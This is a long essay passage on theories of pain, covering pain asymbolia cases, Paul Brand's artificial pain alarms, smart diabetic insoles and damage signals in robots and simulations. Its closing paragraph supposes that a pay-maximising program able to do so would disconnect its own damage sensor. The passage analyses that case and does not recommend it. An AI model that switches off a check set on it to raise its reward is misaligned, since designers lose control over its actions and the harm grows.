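| Body-directed imperativism (Martínez) | A command to deal with damage | A brief pain is no worse than a noise that interrupts just as much |
| Higher-order imperativism (Klein) | A second command, to be rid of the sensation | An order can make a neutral sensation unpleasant, and the body's authority depends on care that reasoning rarely changes |
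| Reflexive imperativism (Barlassina and Hayward) | A command for less of the same experience | Protecting the body is only a means of ending the pain |
| Relational imperativism (Kauppinen) | A report and a command that bear on a concern | The wish for a painkiller comes from a second attitude, not from the unpleasantness itself |

Martínez's concession is the hardest to accept, because a pain seems bad even when it does no other harm. Kauppinen's is easier to accept, but his theory relies heavily on what the person already cares about. A command to protect the body can explain much of what people do when they are hurt, but imperative theories have not yet explained why being hurt is bad for people without also appealing to their concerns or making an unexplained claim about value.

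## Patients in whom pain and its urgency come apart

Evaluativists and imperativists disagree about why pain is unpleasant but agree that someone in severe pain normally wants to do something about it. A few people with certain kinds of brain damage have said that a needle hurt and then held out a hand to be pricked again. Neurologists call this condition pain asymbolia. It is a particular problem for pure imperativism, because a pain that consists only of a command to protect the body should motivate the person who has it.

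### Anna H.

In August 1927, Anna H., a 73-year-old saleswoman who had been healthy until then, arrived at the University of Vienna's psychiatric and neurological clinic with a suspected stroke. Paul Schilder and his student Erwin Stengel published her case in 1928, and *Die Schmerzasymbolie* (Jahn and Steinberg, 2020) retells it. She had trouble with speech (aphasia) and deliberate movements (apraxia), and she reacted strangely to the pinpricks of a routine examination.

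The doctors then pricked, hit and pinched her arms, legs, belly, face and tongue. They poured cold water over her limbs, held a flame to her finger, whistled shrilly beside her ear and burned magnesium wire in front of her eyes. She noticed all of this but did not seem distressed. Sometimes she drew a limb back slightly, or rubbed the spot as if it itched, but she never tried to get away. When the doctors asked whether it hurt, she said yes, and she made remarks such as "Ow, that did me good!" She lifted her skirt to offer them a place on her thigh that they had already pricked. She stayed friendly when they threatened her with a knife and a hammer, and she injured herself with a needle and tweezers, apparently out of curiosity.

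Schilder concluded that the raw material of her perception was intact and that the damage affected a later stage. He didn't think she was just inattentive, because she reacted no more normally when she concentrated on the needle. He also didn't think the stroke had made her numb, because her indifference extended to her whole body. He took the name "asymbolia" from research on language. *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?* (Klein and Duval, 2023) traces the term to an 1870 lecture about patients who could no longer connect words and other signs with their meanings. Schilder thought his patient could similarly no longer connect pain with its meaning.

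Anna H. died three months after her stroke. The autopsy showed a small area of damage in her left frontal lobe and a larger one centred on the left parietal lobe. By 1930, Schilder had collected eleven cases from Vienna and New York, whose causes included strokes, tumours, head injury and syphilis. He believed that the condition was common and that other doctors had mistaken it for inattention, but later researchers have described only a few more patients.

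### Six patients with damage to the insula

*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988), the strictest study, came sixty years after the first. It described six patients, five with strokes and one with bleeding from a head injury. Four had damage in the left half of the brain and two in the right. In all six, the damage included the insula, an area of cortex folded inward at the side of the brain.

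Griffith and Kind (2023) describe the tests in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain*. The researchers applied painful heat, pressed hard on the patients' bodies, overextended their joints, squeezed their calves, and pricked and pinched them. They also threatened them with slaps, punches and needles to the eyes. The patients flinched little or not at all. None groaned or became angry, and some laughed. Five of the six also ignored spoken threats.

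Three patients received electric shocks of increasing strength. On average, they first called the shock painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for five control participants. The range between the shock they first called painful and the one they called intolerable was over 600% greater than in the control group. The usual interpretation is that the patients could still tell when something hurt but minded it much less. However, their pain threshold was also about 30% higher, which could be chance in a group of three or could mean that they felt less.

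Berthier and colleagues had accepted only patients with no deficit in pain perception, so their selection guaranteed that all six could perceive pain. The shock test is better evidence, but someone could pass it by recognising the strength of shock that used to hurt. Bain (2014) reports in *Pains that Don't Hurt* that the patients' hearts sped up and they sweated normally in response to the stimuli. Anna H.'s doctors had looked for changes in her heart rate and pupils and found none, which is one reason to doubt that she and the later patients had exactly the same condition.

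Berthier and colleagues suggested that damage to the insula disconnects the sensory areas of the cortex from the limbic system, brain areas involved in emotion. But damage in this region can also cause pain. In *Operculo-insular pain (parasylvian pain)*, Garcia-Larrea, Perchet and colleagues (2010) identified a distinct pain syndrome in five of 270 patients with abnormal bodily sensations, and linked the syndrome to the insula and adjacent cortex. So the insula can't simply be the place where the brain adds urgency to pain.

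### Pain without painfulness

Nikola Grahek made asymbolia famous among philosophers with his book *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007). He thought that a normal pain combines a sensation, which registers where a stimulus is and how strong it is, with an emotional response that makes it matter. In asymbolia, he thought, only the sensation remains, as "pain without painfulness". Martínez, in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, quotes his description of it as "a blunt, fleshless, inert sensation pointing to nothing beyond itself". If Grahek is right, a pain can be strong and clearly felt and still have no priority.

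Philosophers had earlier discussed similar reports from patients with chronic pain, some of whom say after taking morphine that the pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Others said the same after a lobotomy, an operation in which surgeons cut connections in the frontal lobes. But as Bain points out, people taking morphine for chronic pain still flinch and wince at a pinprick. Lobotomy patients also react normally to new pains. The drug and the operation may therefore remove the anxiety and depression that come with a long illness but leave the pain itself unpleasant. Klein explained the morphine reports this way in 2007.

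His own experience of morphine as a boy with a broken ankle suggested a broader effect. In *Imperativism*, he recalls that the pain was "off down there in my ankle" and seemed to have nothing to do with him. He also stopped caring about the coming surgery and long rehabilitation. Klein and Duval concede that it is hard to introspect accurately on powerful opiates. Opioids also don't always have this effect, since the dental patients who took fentanyl found their pain weaker but just as unpleasant.

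### Whether the command has lost its authority

Asymbolia is harder for Klein's theory to explain than the effects of morphine are. People with asymbolia don't flinch, and most show no sign of suppressing an urge to. If their pain commands them to protect an injured hand, the command has no visible effect.

Klein replies in *What pain asymbolia really shows* that Grahek misdescribed the condition, because these patients are indifferent to every kind of bodily danger. In 1940, Hemphill and Stengel described a man who recognised the horn of an approaching lorry but didn't respond and was almost run over. Klein concludes that asymbolics have lost the capacity to care about their bodies' integrity. On his account, their pains are still commands, but the patients disregard them because the body has lost its authority.

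If this reply is right, nobody should have pains that fail to motivate without some wider detachment from the body. Klein and Duval find older cases that seem to fit. A patient described in 1907 said that being pricked felt as if someone were pricking another person, and in 1928 the French psychologist Pierre Janet quoted a patient who spoke of "a pain that did not reach the soul". But Klein and Duval warn that examiners find it hard to tell someone who feels pain and doesn't care from someone who feels none. Schilder's later view partly supports Klein. In *The Image and Appearance of the Human Body*, he wrote that one could speak of "an asymbolia for danger", though he still thought the weak reaction to pain was the most striking feature.

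The wider indifference is a problem for Grahek, whose theory concerns only pain. He could say that the patients' brains no longer link the sight of a hammer with being hurt. But people who have never felt pain still try to avoid injury, so avoiding a hammer doesn't depend on expecting it to hurt. Someone who understands and believes a spoken warning shouldn't need the link either.

Bain accepts that asymbolics don't care about their bodies, but he denies that this saves Klein's theory. He imagines an asymbolic called Abe, who leaves his hand in scalding water and laughs. If the water feels unpleasant to Abe, he should want the feeling to stop whether or not he cares about the hand. It is also unclear why he would deny that it was unpleasant, and why he wouldn't grimace or get angry with whoever put his hand there.

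Klein could answer that Abe's pain is not unpleasant, because Abe receives the command to protect his hand but not the second command, to be rid of the sensation. But Klein would still have to explain why someone who stops caring about his hand would also lose a command about a sensation.

Bain thinks evaluativism can explain this. If a rock is falling towards a vase and only you care about the vase, only you will be afraid for it. Similarly, Abe's experience can represent his hand as damaged, but it can't represent the damage as bad for him unless he cares about the hand. Bain identifies a pain's unpleasantness with that representation of badness, so on his view Abe's pain isn't unpleasant, and Abe ignores both the hammer and the hot water because he doesn't care about his hand.

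An imperativist could also use this explanation. On Kauppinen's theory too, a pain should stop being unpleasant once the person no longer cares about her body. So asymbolia counts against an imperativism that makes no use of care, but it doesn't clearly favour evaluativism over every imperativist theory.

Thirst is awkward for both Bain and Klein because an asymbolic patient in the 1928 report drank when thirsty. Bain suggests that such a patient may have stopped caring whether her body is damaged while still caring whether its needs are met, but he offers no independent evidence for this distinction. Klein needs something like it even more, because he counts thirst among the body's commands. If the body has lost its authority, it's strange that the patient still obeys its command to drink.

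Martínez raises a different difficulty. A song stuck in someone's head can spoil her concentration even if she doesn't care what the words mean. If the commands in asymbolics' pains still took priority over everything else, they should be at least as distracting, yet the patients seem to ignore them effortlessly. Researchers could test this by giving asymbolics a task and measuring whether a needle prick slows them down, but none of the reports described here includes such a test.

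Martínez argues that in these patients the brain never issues the command to fix the damage. Signals early in the brain's processing carry information mostly about the body, such as how hot the skin is. The brain then combines this information with the person's goals and situation, and the results increasingly concern what to do. Limbic areas handle the last stage, which determines whether the damage calls for a command to fix it. If injury destroys these areas or cuts them off, the person still has a description of the damage but receives no command.

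This "Grahek-style imperativism" explains why a patient might recognise a burn and smile at it. It is a hybrid theory because it treats the surviving sensation as a report, so it does not support pure imperativism. It does not easily explain the patients who ignored spoken threats, because the words should have reached them without passing through the damaged pain pathway. Martínez allows that a lack of concern for the body may be part of the explanation.

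### Whether the patients feel pain at all

All these philosophers accept the patients' reports that they feel pain. Griffith and Kind think the case reports don't justify this. After one of Schilder and Stengel's patients was pricked on the hand, the examiner asked, "Did that hurt?" She said that it did, but that she didn't know what it was. She said that perhaps her heart hurt, and touched her chest. The question invited her to say yes, and she put the pain in the wrong place.

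Other patients said they felt no pain. Schilder and Stengel summarised ten cases in 1931, and two of those patients remembered the doctors hurting them but said they hadn't felt it. In a 1948 study by Rubins and Friedman, two patients repeatedly denied that a pinprick hurt, even when it drew blood. Another sometimes gave a feeble "ouch" but never pulled away.

Many of the patients also had trouble understanding or producing language. Five of the ten in the 1931 summary recovered from asymbolia as their understanding of speech returned. They may have been unable until then to describe what they felt, or the same swelling or bleeding may have disturbed two neighbouring functions and then subsided. A few patients had asymbolia with little or no trouble with language, and their reports deserve more weight.

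Griffith and Kind compare asymbolia to muteness, which can result from brain damage or from the loss of the vocal cords. They suggest that indifference to noxious stimuli is a symptom of several conditions, some of which may change how pain feels while others leave patients unable to make sense of it. Bain handles denials of pain differently, by counting people as asymbolic only if they say they feel pain. This gives philosophers a more clearly defined category, but it uses the disputed reports to select the patients. He admits that the detailed studies are old and few, and he makes his conclusions conditional on the existence of people like Abe.

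Griffith and Kind also argue, independently of the evidence, that if every pain must have both a sensory and an emotional part, as they take Grahek to hold, then whatever asymbolics have left is not pain. This works against someone who thinks that pain has essential parts, but not against someone who thinks that pains merely tend to have a set of features and that an unusual pain may lack one of them. The dispute is then partly about the word "pain", and Bain suspects that our ordinary concept doesn't settle it. For the question of priority, it matters more that the patients felt something when the needle went in, as Griffith and Kind agree they did.

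### An unpleasant feeling somewhere in the arm

Grahek paired asymbolia with a case that seemed to be its opposite. In *Pain affect without pain sensation in a patient with a postcentral lesion* (1999), Markus Ploner and colleagues reported on a 57-year-old man who had had a stroke in the area on the right side of the brain that receives touch signals from the body. They stimulated his skin with a laser. According to Bain, a stimulus strong enough to hurt on the unaffected side gave him, on the affected side, a feeling he called "clearly unpleasant" and very much wanted to avoid. But he denied that it was even a slight pain. He rejected descriptions such as "burning" and "pinprick-like", and could place the feeling only "somewhere between fingertips and shoulder".

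This case fits hybrid theories well. The man had apparently lost the information about what was happening and where, but still felt something that pressed him to act. Klein could say that the man was in pain but failed to recognise it, because the stroke had removed some neutral sensation that normally accompanies pain. But if such a sensation almost always comes with pain, Bain sees little reason to deny that it is part of the pain. Alternatively, the man may have had an ordinary pain that was too vague for him to identify. Someone who has lost fine sensation in an arm might well struggle to say whether a feeling there burns or stings.

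The argument rests on one patient. Even on Grahek's reading, the man could no longer feel the pain's location or quality but still felt its unpleasantness. He could hardly describe the feeling, but he wanted to avoid it.

### People who have never felt pain

In 1955, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a story about Richard M., an eight-year-old boy who had felt no pain since birth. He showed his father a bleeding hand and asked, "Daddy, does this hurt?" According to Jahn and Steinberg, the magazine presented this as a case of pain asymbolia, but most specialists would now call it congenital insensitivity to pain. Bain notes that asymbolics, by contrast, felt pain normally for years before their brain damage, still have working nerves in their limbs, and seem to know what pain is.

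Children with congenital insensitivity to pain bite their tongues and lips, burn themselves on stoves and in baths, and walk on broken bones. Adults often have badly damaged joints. Few of these injuries are fatal on their own, but they accumulate, and Klein blames them for most early deaths among people with the condition.

Most of these people learn early that fire burns and that bones break, and they try to avoid being hurt. This knowledge is poor protection because they have to remember to use it. Someone leaning on a hot radiator has to look at her arm to discover the burn, and she has no reason to look while absorbed in a book. Other damage is invisible, and nobody could follow a rule all day to make the small changes of posture that nociception normally prompts.

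People who cannot feel pain can easily neglect an injury even after it has been discovered. A boy who knows that his ankle is broken may agree to rest it, then see his friends playing football and want to join them. If he could feel pain, every step would remind him of the injury, however firmly he had decided to play. Without it, he has only the doctor's advice, which he can consider once and forget. Engineers met the same difficulty when they gave artificial alarms to leprosy patients.

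Bain reports that asymbolics seem even worse than people with congenital insensitivity at learning which situations to avoid. If so, pain gives little protection to people who don't care about their bodies, and people who do care have some protection even without pain. But the comparison comes from a few patients, and the asymbolics had brain damage that might have affected learning in general.

Richard probably lacked more than the feeling of pain. In the best-understood forms of congenital insensitivity, the nerve fibres that carry damage signals are missing or don't work, so the brain receives no signal to prioritise. These cases are strong evidence that people need a high-priority damage signal to protect themselves, but they can't show whether people have to feel it.

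### Priority without feeling

To show that it doesn't, researchers would need a patient much like the woman with the sprained ankle. She would stop walking, keep weight off the foot, find it hard to attend to anything else and get up only for something important. But when asked what she felt in the ankle, she would understand the question and sincerely answer that she felt nothing.

None of the patients described here is like this. The asymbolics in the 1988 study came closest to having a response without distress, since their hearts sped up when a needle went in, but a faster heartbeat doesn't protect the hand. Ploner's patient had the urgency, but it came with a feeling. A spinal reflex can pull a limb away before anything hurts, but it is over in a moment and doesn't compete with goals such as catching a train or keeping a promise to a friend.

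Doctors might also overlook such a patient. Seeing her guard the ankle, they would probably decide that she was in pain and too proud or too confused to admit it. Strokes and tumours seldom destroy only one function, so a brain injury large enough to abolish the feeling of pain might also abolish the brain's ability to rank bodily damage against other demands. So few patients are on record, and doctors examined most of them decades ago without modern brain scans, that the lack of a clear case is weak evidence that there couldn't be one.

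## Artificial damage signals in patients and robots

Doctors have not described a patient who guards an injured ankle while feeling nothing in it. Engineers have tried to produce similar behavior by giving artificial alarms to people who can't feel pain. They have also built robots that protect themselves from damage, without claiming that the robots feel anything.

### Paul Brand's substitute for pain

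Leprosy destroys nerves in the cooler parts of the body, such as the hands and feet, and many patients lose fingers and toes. Paul Brand, a hand surgeon who treated leprosy patients in India and later in the United States, came to think that patients were injuring themselves because nothing warned them to stop. Doctors had previously assumed that the flesh rotted away. *The Gift Nobody Wants* (Brand and Yancey, 1993) describes an old man in New Guinea, with no fingers left, who reached into a fire for a yam that had fallen among the coals, then went back to his seat.

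Brand found that warning people to be careful did little good. At the national leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, he applied for a grant to build "A Practical Substitute for Pain". The system would have a sensor in place of the nerve ending, a wire in place of the nerve, and a device to warn the patient of danger. The National Institutes of Health had received proposals for reducing pain but never one for creating it, and they agreed to fund the project.

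Engineers at Louisiana State University made the sensors, metal discs smaller than a shirt button. Pressure changed their electrical resistance. Brand's team put several into a glove and a sock. One engineer joked that healthy people would want the system too, since it would warn them of danger without hurting.

The team had to decide how much pressure should set off the alarm. The glove had to let a patient grip a fork but not a piece of broken glass, and the sock had to allow an occasional jump over a puddle. Brand also knew from earlier research that the worst injuries came from ordinary pressures repeated thousands of times, as in walking. Living tissue adjusts its threshold in response to such stress. An infected finger, for example, can become ten times as sensitive to pain, which discourages people from using it. The discs could not adjust, so the team compromised on fixed thresholds.

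The discs also tended to fail after a few hundred uses, and short circuits caused false alarms. Each disc cost about $450, and one long walk could ruin a sock worth $2,000. Soon patients worried more about protecting the sensors than about protecting themselves.

The first alarm, a device like a hearing aid, hummed at normal pressures, buzzed when there was slight danger, and made a piercing noise when the danger was serious. Patients heard the noise and carried on. A man turning a screwdriver too hard would decide the glove was giving another false signal and keep turning. Blinking lights worked no better.

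Brand's team resorted to pain only after trying these alternatives. A graduate student built a small coil that gave a harmless but painful electric shock. The coil had to go on a part of the body that could still feel, so the team taped it to the armpit, which is warm enough that leprosy usually spares it. Some volunteers dropped out. Those who stayed tended to resent the shocks as punishment for breaking rules.

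Brand knew the project had failed when he saw Charles, one of his most conscientious volunteers, repairing a motorcycle. Charles pushed hard on a wrench to loosen a rusted bolt, then jerked backward when the coil shocked him. He thought for a moment, reached under his armpit and disconnected a wire. He forced the bolt loose and reconnected the wire.

Brand abandoned the scheme after five years and more than a million dollars. The most elaborate glove had twenty sensors and cost nearly $10,000. He concluded that pain protects people because it is unpleasant and because it lasts as long as the danger does, whether they want it to or not. His alarm was less unpleasant and did not persist as reliably.

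### Why the alarms failed

The sounds and lights did not hurt, which may explain why people ignored the noise. One of the engineers, Professor Tims, told Brand that they would never protect these patients' limbs "unless the signal really hurts". But the shocks did hurt, and they failed too. A shock made Charles stop for a moment but did not make him leave the bolt alone.

Brand mainly blamed the patients' control over the system. His story of the basketball player Bob Gross, whose nerves worked normally, supports this view. A team doctor injected a strong painkiller into Gross's badly injured ankle so that he could play. During the game a bone in the ankle broke with a loud snap, and Gross ran up and down the court twice before he fell. Without the injection, he would presumably have felt pain in the right place and for a good reason, but it could not protect him once the doctor had switched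 it off. Brand also thought that most of his patients with rheumatoid arthritis, who begged him for relief, would destroy their hands within days or weeks if they could switch off their pain.

However, patients had different kinds of control over the two alarms. Those who ignored the piercing noise acted against it without needing to turn it off, much as someone might limp to a station on a sprained ankle, though it seems to have taken them little effort. Charles switched the signal off. Locking the wire in place would have stopped him, but it would not have given the noise any more influence over the man with the screwdriver.

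The shocks also had no natural connection to the hand. Brand thought this was why patients resented them instead of wanting to protect themselves. Imperative theories can make the point more precise, because in Klein's schema the command in a pain specifies the body part to protect. A pain in the armpit would command Charles to protect his armpit, and he could obey it by unplugging the wire. The wrench threatened his hand, but he received no command to protect it. An evaluativist could similarly say that the shock made something seem bad about his armpit but not about his hand.

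Fulkerson and Cohen cite Brand's patients as evidence that a warning must cause suffering to motivate people as pain does. But they add in a footnote that the suffering moved patients to get rid of the alarm, not to avoid the harm it signalled. This fits their view that pain gives people one motive to deal with its cause and another to end the experience. With a sprained ankle, sitting down serves both motives by protecting the ligament and easing the pain. But Brand's wire let Charles end the experience in a second without doing anything to protect his hand.

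Another patient at Carville, Pedro, shows what a better connection might achieve. He had lost all feeling in his left hand except in a nickel-sized spot on the palm. He used this spot to test the temperature of a coffee cup before picking it up, and he had kept the hand free of damage for fifteen years. His case fits all three explanations, since the spot could presumably hurt, it belonged to the hand, and he could not unplug it. But Pedro often used it like a thermometer, before anything hurt, so accurate information from the right place may have helped him as much as pain did.

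A more ordinary explanation for the failure is that patients learned to ignore the alarm because of its false alarms, as people ignore a smoke detector that goes off whenever they make toast. Brand described the project in a memoir about two decades later, without saying how many patients took part or how often they obeyed the alarm. His team never tested a reliable alarm that was painless but impossible to turn off. It is therefore unclear from the project whether the alarm needed to hurt, or only needed to be accurate and out of the patient's control.

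### Alerts for feet that cannot feel

Diabetes can also destroy the nerves in people's feet, and Brand found that diabetic patients injured themselves in much the same way as his leprosy patients. In the United States at the time, diabetics had about 100,000 amputations a year. Brand persuaded John Davidson, who ran a large diabetes clinic in Atlanta, to look at his patients' feet. Davidson hired a foot specialist and made every patient take off their shoes and socks at each check-up. He found that 150 of his patients had undergone amputations in the previous year, most of which his staff had not known about. According to Brand and Yancey, the clinic soon halved its amputation rate, even though the patients had not regained any feeling in their feet.

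More recent devices alert patients themselves. In *Innovative intelligent insole system reduces diabetic foot ulcer recurrence at plantar sites*, Abbott, Chatwin and colleagues (2019) studied people with diabetes and nerve damage who had recently had an ulcer on the sole of the foot. All of them wore insoles that measured pressure throughout the day. When the pressure was abnormal, one group's smartwatches vibrated and made a sound (Manchester Metropolitan University, 2018), and gave instructions for taking pressure off the foot. The other group received no alerts.

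Over 18 months, the group without alerts developed ten ulcers in 8,638 days of observation, in total across patients. The group with alerts developed four in 11,835 days, a 71% lower rate, although the confidence interval runs from a 7% to a 91% reduction. Six of 26 patients without alerts and four of 32 with them developed an ulcer, a smaller difference that could easily be chance. Only 58 of the 90 patients who joined completed the study, and the maker of the insoles paid for part of it. The trial is therefore encouraging but not strong evidence that alerts work.

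Patients also seem to have learned from the alerts. The university reports that they found out which activities, such as driving, put the most pressure on their feet. Diabetic Foot Online's *An intelligent insole system with personalised digital feedback reduces foot pressures* (2021) summarises a later report on 46 patients, in which 18 months of feedback lowered the pressure and produced a learning response. According to an entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, Britain's National Health Service will not provide smart insoles without more evidence, and researchers hope to run a national trial with more than 900 people.

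The watch lacked everything that Brand thought his alarm was missing:

| Signal | Did it hurt? | Could the patient stop it? | Was it felt in the threatened part? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand's sounds and lights | no | yes | no | patients carried on |
| Brand's shocks | yes | yes | no | Charles unplugged the wire |
| Smartwatch alerts | no | yes | no | fewer ulcers |

Brand's sounds and the smartwatch alerts have the same answers in the middle three columns, but only the alerts seem to have helped, so something else must have made a difference. Reliability may be part of the explanation. Acting on the alerts was also easier, because shifting a foot takes a moment, whereas Charles would have had to give up on his motorcycle. Among the 40 patients who used the system most consistently, the rate of ulcers was 86% lower with alerts than without. This suggests that an ordinary alert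 can protect people who are willing to act on it, though such people may also look after their feet better in other ways.

An artificial hand can also respond before its wearer decides to. *A hybrid sensory feedback system for thermal nociceptive warning and protection* describes a prosthetic hand that warns amputees when an object is dangerously hot. The wearers let go voluntarily in one test, and in another the hand also had an automatic withdrawal reflex to reinforce their response. *Recent Advances in Tactile Sensory Systems* describes an electronic skin that lets the user of a prosthetic hand tell painful touches from painless ones. Such a signal would be a fairer test of Brand's idea than a shock in the armpit, provided that the wearer felt it in the missing hand.

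### Robots that pull away

In a robot, an engineer can connect the damage signal directly to the motors. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) set out an influential design in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*. Despite the title, they explain that their work concerns nociceptive signals, not the emotional experience of pain.

Their robot has a simulated skin two centimetres thick, filled with artificial nerve cells. When something presses on a cell, the cell sends a pulse, rests briefly, and fires again if the pressure continues. An object that pushes deeper into the skin reaches more cells and produces more pulses. Other pulses reflect the speed of the contact, the stress it causes and how often it has happened.

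The controller treats the arm as if a spring were pulling it towards a target position. Leaving out the terms for damping and gravity, the turning force at the joints is:

τ = K(s)[q_d(s) − q] + τ_ff(s)

Here q is the arm's current position, q_d is the target, K is the spring's stiffness, and s is the damage signal. The signal can move the target away from the contact, stiffen the spring, and add a push, τ_ff.

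Kuehn and Haddadin sort contacts into four classes. The robot corrects for the disturbance and continues its task if the contact causes "no pain". It withdraws smoothly from "light pain" and comes back when the contact ends. It withdraws faster and further from "moderate pain". "Severe pain" makes it abandon the task and stop resisting, and it cannot resume until a person intervenes. They tested the design on a robot arm with a sensitive fingertip, and a person pressed the fingertip with a finger. In another test, the arm touched a plastic cup of boiling water, moved each joint by five degrees and waited four seconds before returning.

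Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026), in *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, extended this work to an arm covered with ten pressure-sensitive pads. When someone presses a pad hard enough, the arm saves its position, pauses its task and withdraws, then returns to the saved position and continues. A processor handles an interrupt in much the same way, saving its place in the program so it can resume. A new or stronger touch during the withdrawal can change the movement, so one damage signal can modify the response to another.

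The strength of the response depends on a number between 0 and 1, which Babayeva and colleagues call the pain gain. It stays at 0 until the pressure in a pad rises by 6 hectopascals, then climbs to 0.35 at a rise of 12 and to 1 at a rise of 20. They chose these thresholds by trying different values on their own robot.

They then compared three ways of withdrawing. One made the same movement wherever someone touched the arm, one imitated human reflexes, and one moved the touched pad directly away from the contact. Fifteen people played a game in which they pressed the pads and watched the arm react. The fixed movement got most of the votes for the safest-feeling reflex, probably because people could predict it. The imitation of human reflexes did not come first on any measure, and it sometimes swung part of the arm towards the person. The results concern people's impressions of the robot rather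 than how well it avoids damage, but they show that an effective reflex need not copy a human one.

Other engineers have built robots that respond to damage signals without involving the main processor. In *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (2026), researchers pressed a pin into a robot's fingertip sensor. Once the pin passed a set depth, a circuit beside the sensor triggered the motor command. The electronic skin in City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) also triggers protective reflexes without central processing. The arm moves before the robot's main program can determine whether the signal should take priority over its task, just as a person pulls a hand from a flame before considering whether to.

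According to TechSpot, each sensor in the Hong Kong skin also regularly sends a pulse to confirm that it is still there, and the network marks the area as damaged if the pulses stop. People have no comparable system. Brand once discovered that half of his foot was numb only when he took off his shoes to go to bed.

### Putting a price on damage

A reflex protects a robot from a sudden contact, but it does not help the robot plan. An engineer can instead make damage count against the robot while it learns. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), researchers trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. They calculated the score roughly as follows:

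score = task reward − w × damage

The designers choose the weight w, which sets how much of the task reward a given amount of damage cancels. The damage can be to any object, not just the robot. When the task was to put down a plate, robots that learned with the penalty did so safely more than 80% of the time, while robots that learned from the task reward alone almost never did.

With a penalty of this kind, a large enough reward can always justify some damage. The robot also needs many rounds of practice to learn from the penalty, during which it can break things without serious consequences. People cannot practise this way because they have no spare knees to damage.

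### A knee that has to last a career

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulated a worker in that position. A floor layer's best-paid work wears out his knees, and he doesn't know how quickly his own will wear. He could find out by carrying on until they failed, but the knowledge would then come too late. In the simulation, a knee loses some of its sound tissue, M, in each period:

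M_next = M − d/κ

The wear d depends on the work and the state of the knee. The resistance κ varies from one body to another, and the program that chooses the work never learns its value. The program receives only a damage signal, which is stronger when the work is harder on the knee and when the knee is already worn. The signal fades when the worker switches to gentler work.

Once a year, the program divides the worker's time among several activities. It looks for the shares a_j that bring in the most pay without exceeding a cap on the damage signal:

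maximise Σ a_j y_j, subject to Σ a_j c_j ≤ τ

Here y_j is the reward for activity j, c_j is the damage signal the program has stored for it, and τ is the cap, which Maass sets at 0.38. A higher reward can outweigh the penalty in *OopsieVerse*, but not this cap. Maass calls c_j a "felt cost" but states that "nothing affective is implemented", and c_j is only a stored number.

An example with invented figures shows why the record matters. Laying floors pays 10 and gives a signal of 0.6, fitting skirting boards pays 8 and gives 0.5, and cutting boards at a bench pays 6 and gives 0.2. The program counts unrecorded work as giving no signal. In the first year it has no records, so it chooses floors. The signal is over the cap, so in the second year it cuts floors to 63% of the time, which lowers the calculated signal to 0.38 (0.63 × 0.6), and fills the rest with skirting boards. These turn out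 to be hard on the knees too, so in the third year it tries cutting boards at the bench.

| Year | Program that keeps every record | Program that keeps only last year's records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% floors | 100% floors |
| 2 | 63% floors, 37% skirting boards | 63% floors, 37% skirting boards |
| 3 | 63% floors, 37% bench | 63% floors, 37% bench |
| 4 | 45% floors, 55% bench | 63% floors, 37% skirting boards |

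By the fourth year, the forgetful program has lost its record of skirting boards and goes back to them. It will alternate between skirting boards and the bench for the rest of the career, with the true signal exceeding the cap every year. The other program now has records for all three activities and finds a mix that actually meets the cap (0.45 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.38).

Maass ran the full version, with eight kinds of working day, on 2,000 simulated knees:

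| How the program chose the work | Average age at which the career ended | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the signal and worked at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Used only the latest signal | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Used the signal and remembered it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Spared the knee from the first day | 61.5 | 34.4 |

The signal and the memory together added 4.4 years, while the signal alone added only about one. The program that used only the latest signal went back to heavy work 6.6 times in a career, and the one with memory never did. Sparing the knee from the start gave the longest career but a lower output, and required knowing in advance which work was gentlest. About 69% of the knees lasted longer with the signal and memory, and none gave out earlier.

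Brand thought that an alarm had to last as long as the danger. In Maass's simulation, the signal fades as soon as the worker changes jobs, but the record of it keeps him away from the harmful work. The patients with smart insoles may have benefited similarly from learning which activities to watch. Memory can therefore partly replace the persistent signal Brand wanted, at least for someone who consults that memory.

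Memory did not always help. A simulated care robot that lifted patients stayed in service for 323 months with the signal, compared with 51.5 without it, but adding memory shortened the 323 months by 34. The robot could already work out how much each job strained it, so memory gave it no new information. The result for knees also depends on workers being free to kneel a great deal. When Maass limited kneeling for every worker, the signal and memory shortened the average career by a year. In a test with programs that learned by reinforcement, removing every form of memory made careers slightly longer, contrary to Maass's prediction. Maass suspects that the programs without memory learned more easily because they had less to take in.

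Another simulation bears more directly on whether a damage signal has to be unpleasant. Maass trained programs to run a fleet of machines. Each machine had a hidden vulnerability to one kind of work and was beyond repair after its third incident. With both the damage signal and memory, the fleet lost 15% of its machines. It lost 55% without the signal and 53% without the memory. Maass then removed the penalty that the programs received whenever the signal was high, and likened this condition to pain asymbolia. The fleet lost 9%, but the difference from 15% was not statistically significant.

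The penalty made no difference because a broken machine earned nothing, so the programs already had an incentive to respond to the signal and could use it as plain information. The comparison with asymbolia is therefore loose, since people with asymbolia seem to make little use of what they know about danger. If they have stopped caring about their bodies, as Klein and Bain think, they lack an equivalent of the programs' incentive to keep the machine working.

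### What the designers decided

These robots and simulations show that a damage signal can interrupt a task, limit what a machine does next, and lengthen its working life, even though nobody designed the signal to be felt. They are weaker evidence about rankings like the one the woman with the sprained ankle has to make between an injury and a promise to a friend. The arm with the pressure pads had only one task to return to. Maass's floor layer chose among several activities, but their rewards were all measured in the same units.

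The designers also decided in advance whether the machine could ignore the signal. Kuehn and Haddadin wrote the rule that severe pain ends the task. Maass's program could choose between floors and skirting boards, but it could not raise the cap or disconnect the sensor.

Suppose the program could have disconnected the sensor. In the example above, the program that kept every record earned 7.8 in the fourth year (0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 6). Without the sensor or its records, it could have laid floors all year and earned 10. Because it maximizes only one year's pay at a time, it would have disconnected the sensor, as Charles did, and ruined the knee sooner, even though it didn't dislike the signal. A program that also counted later years' pay might have left the sensor connected.

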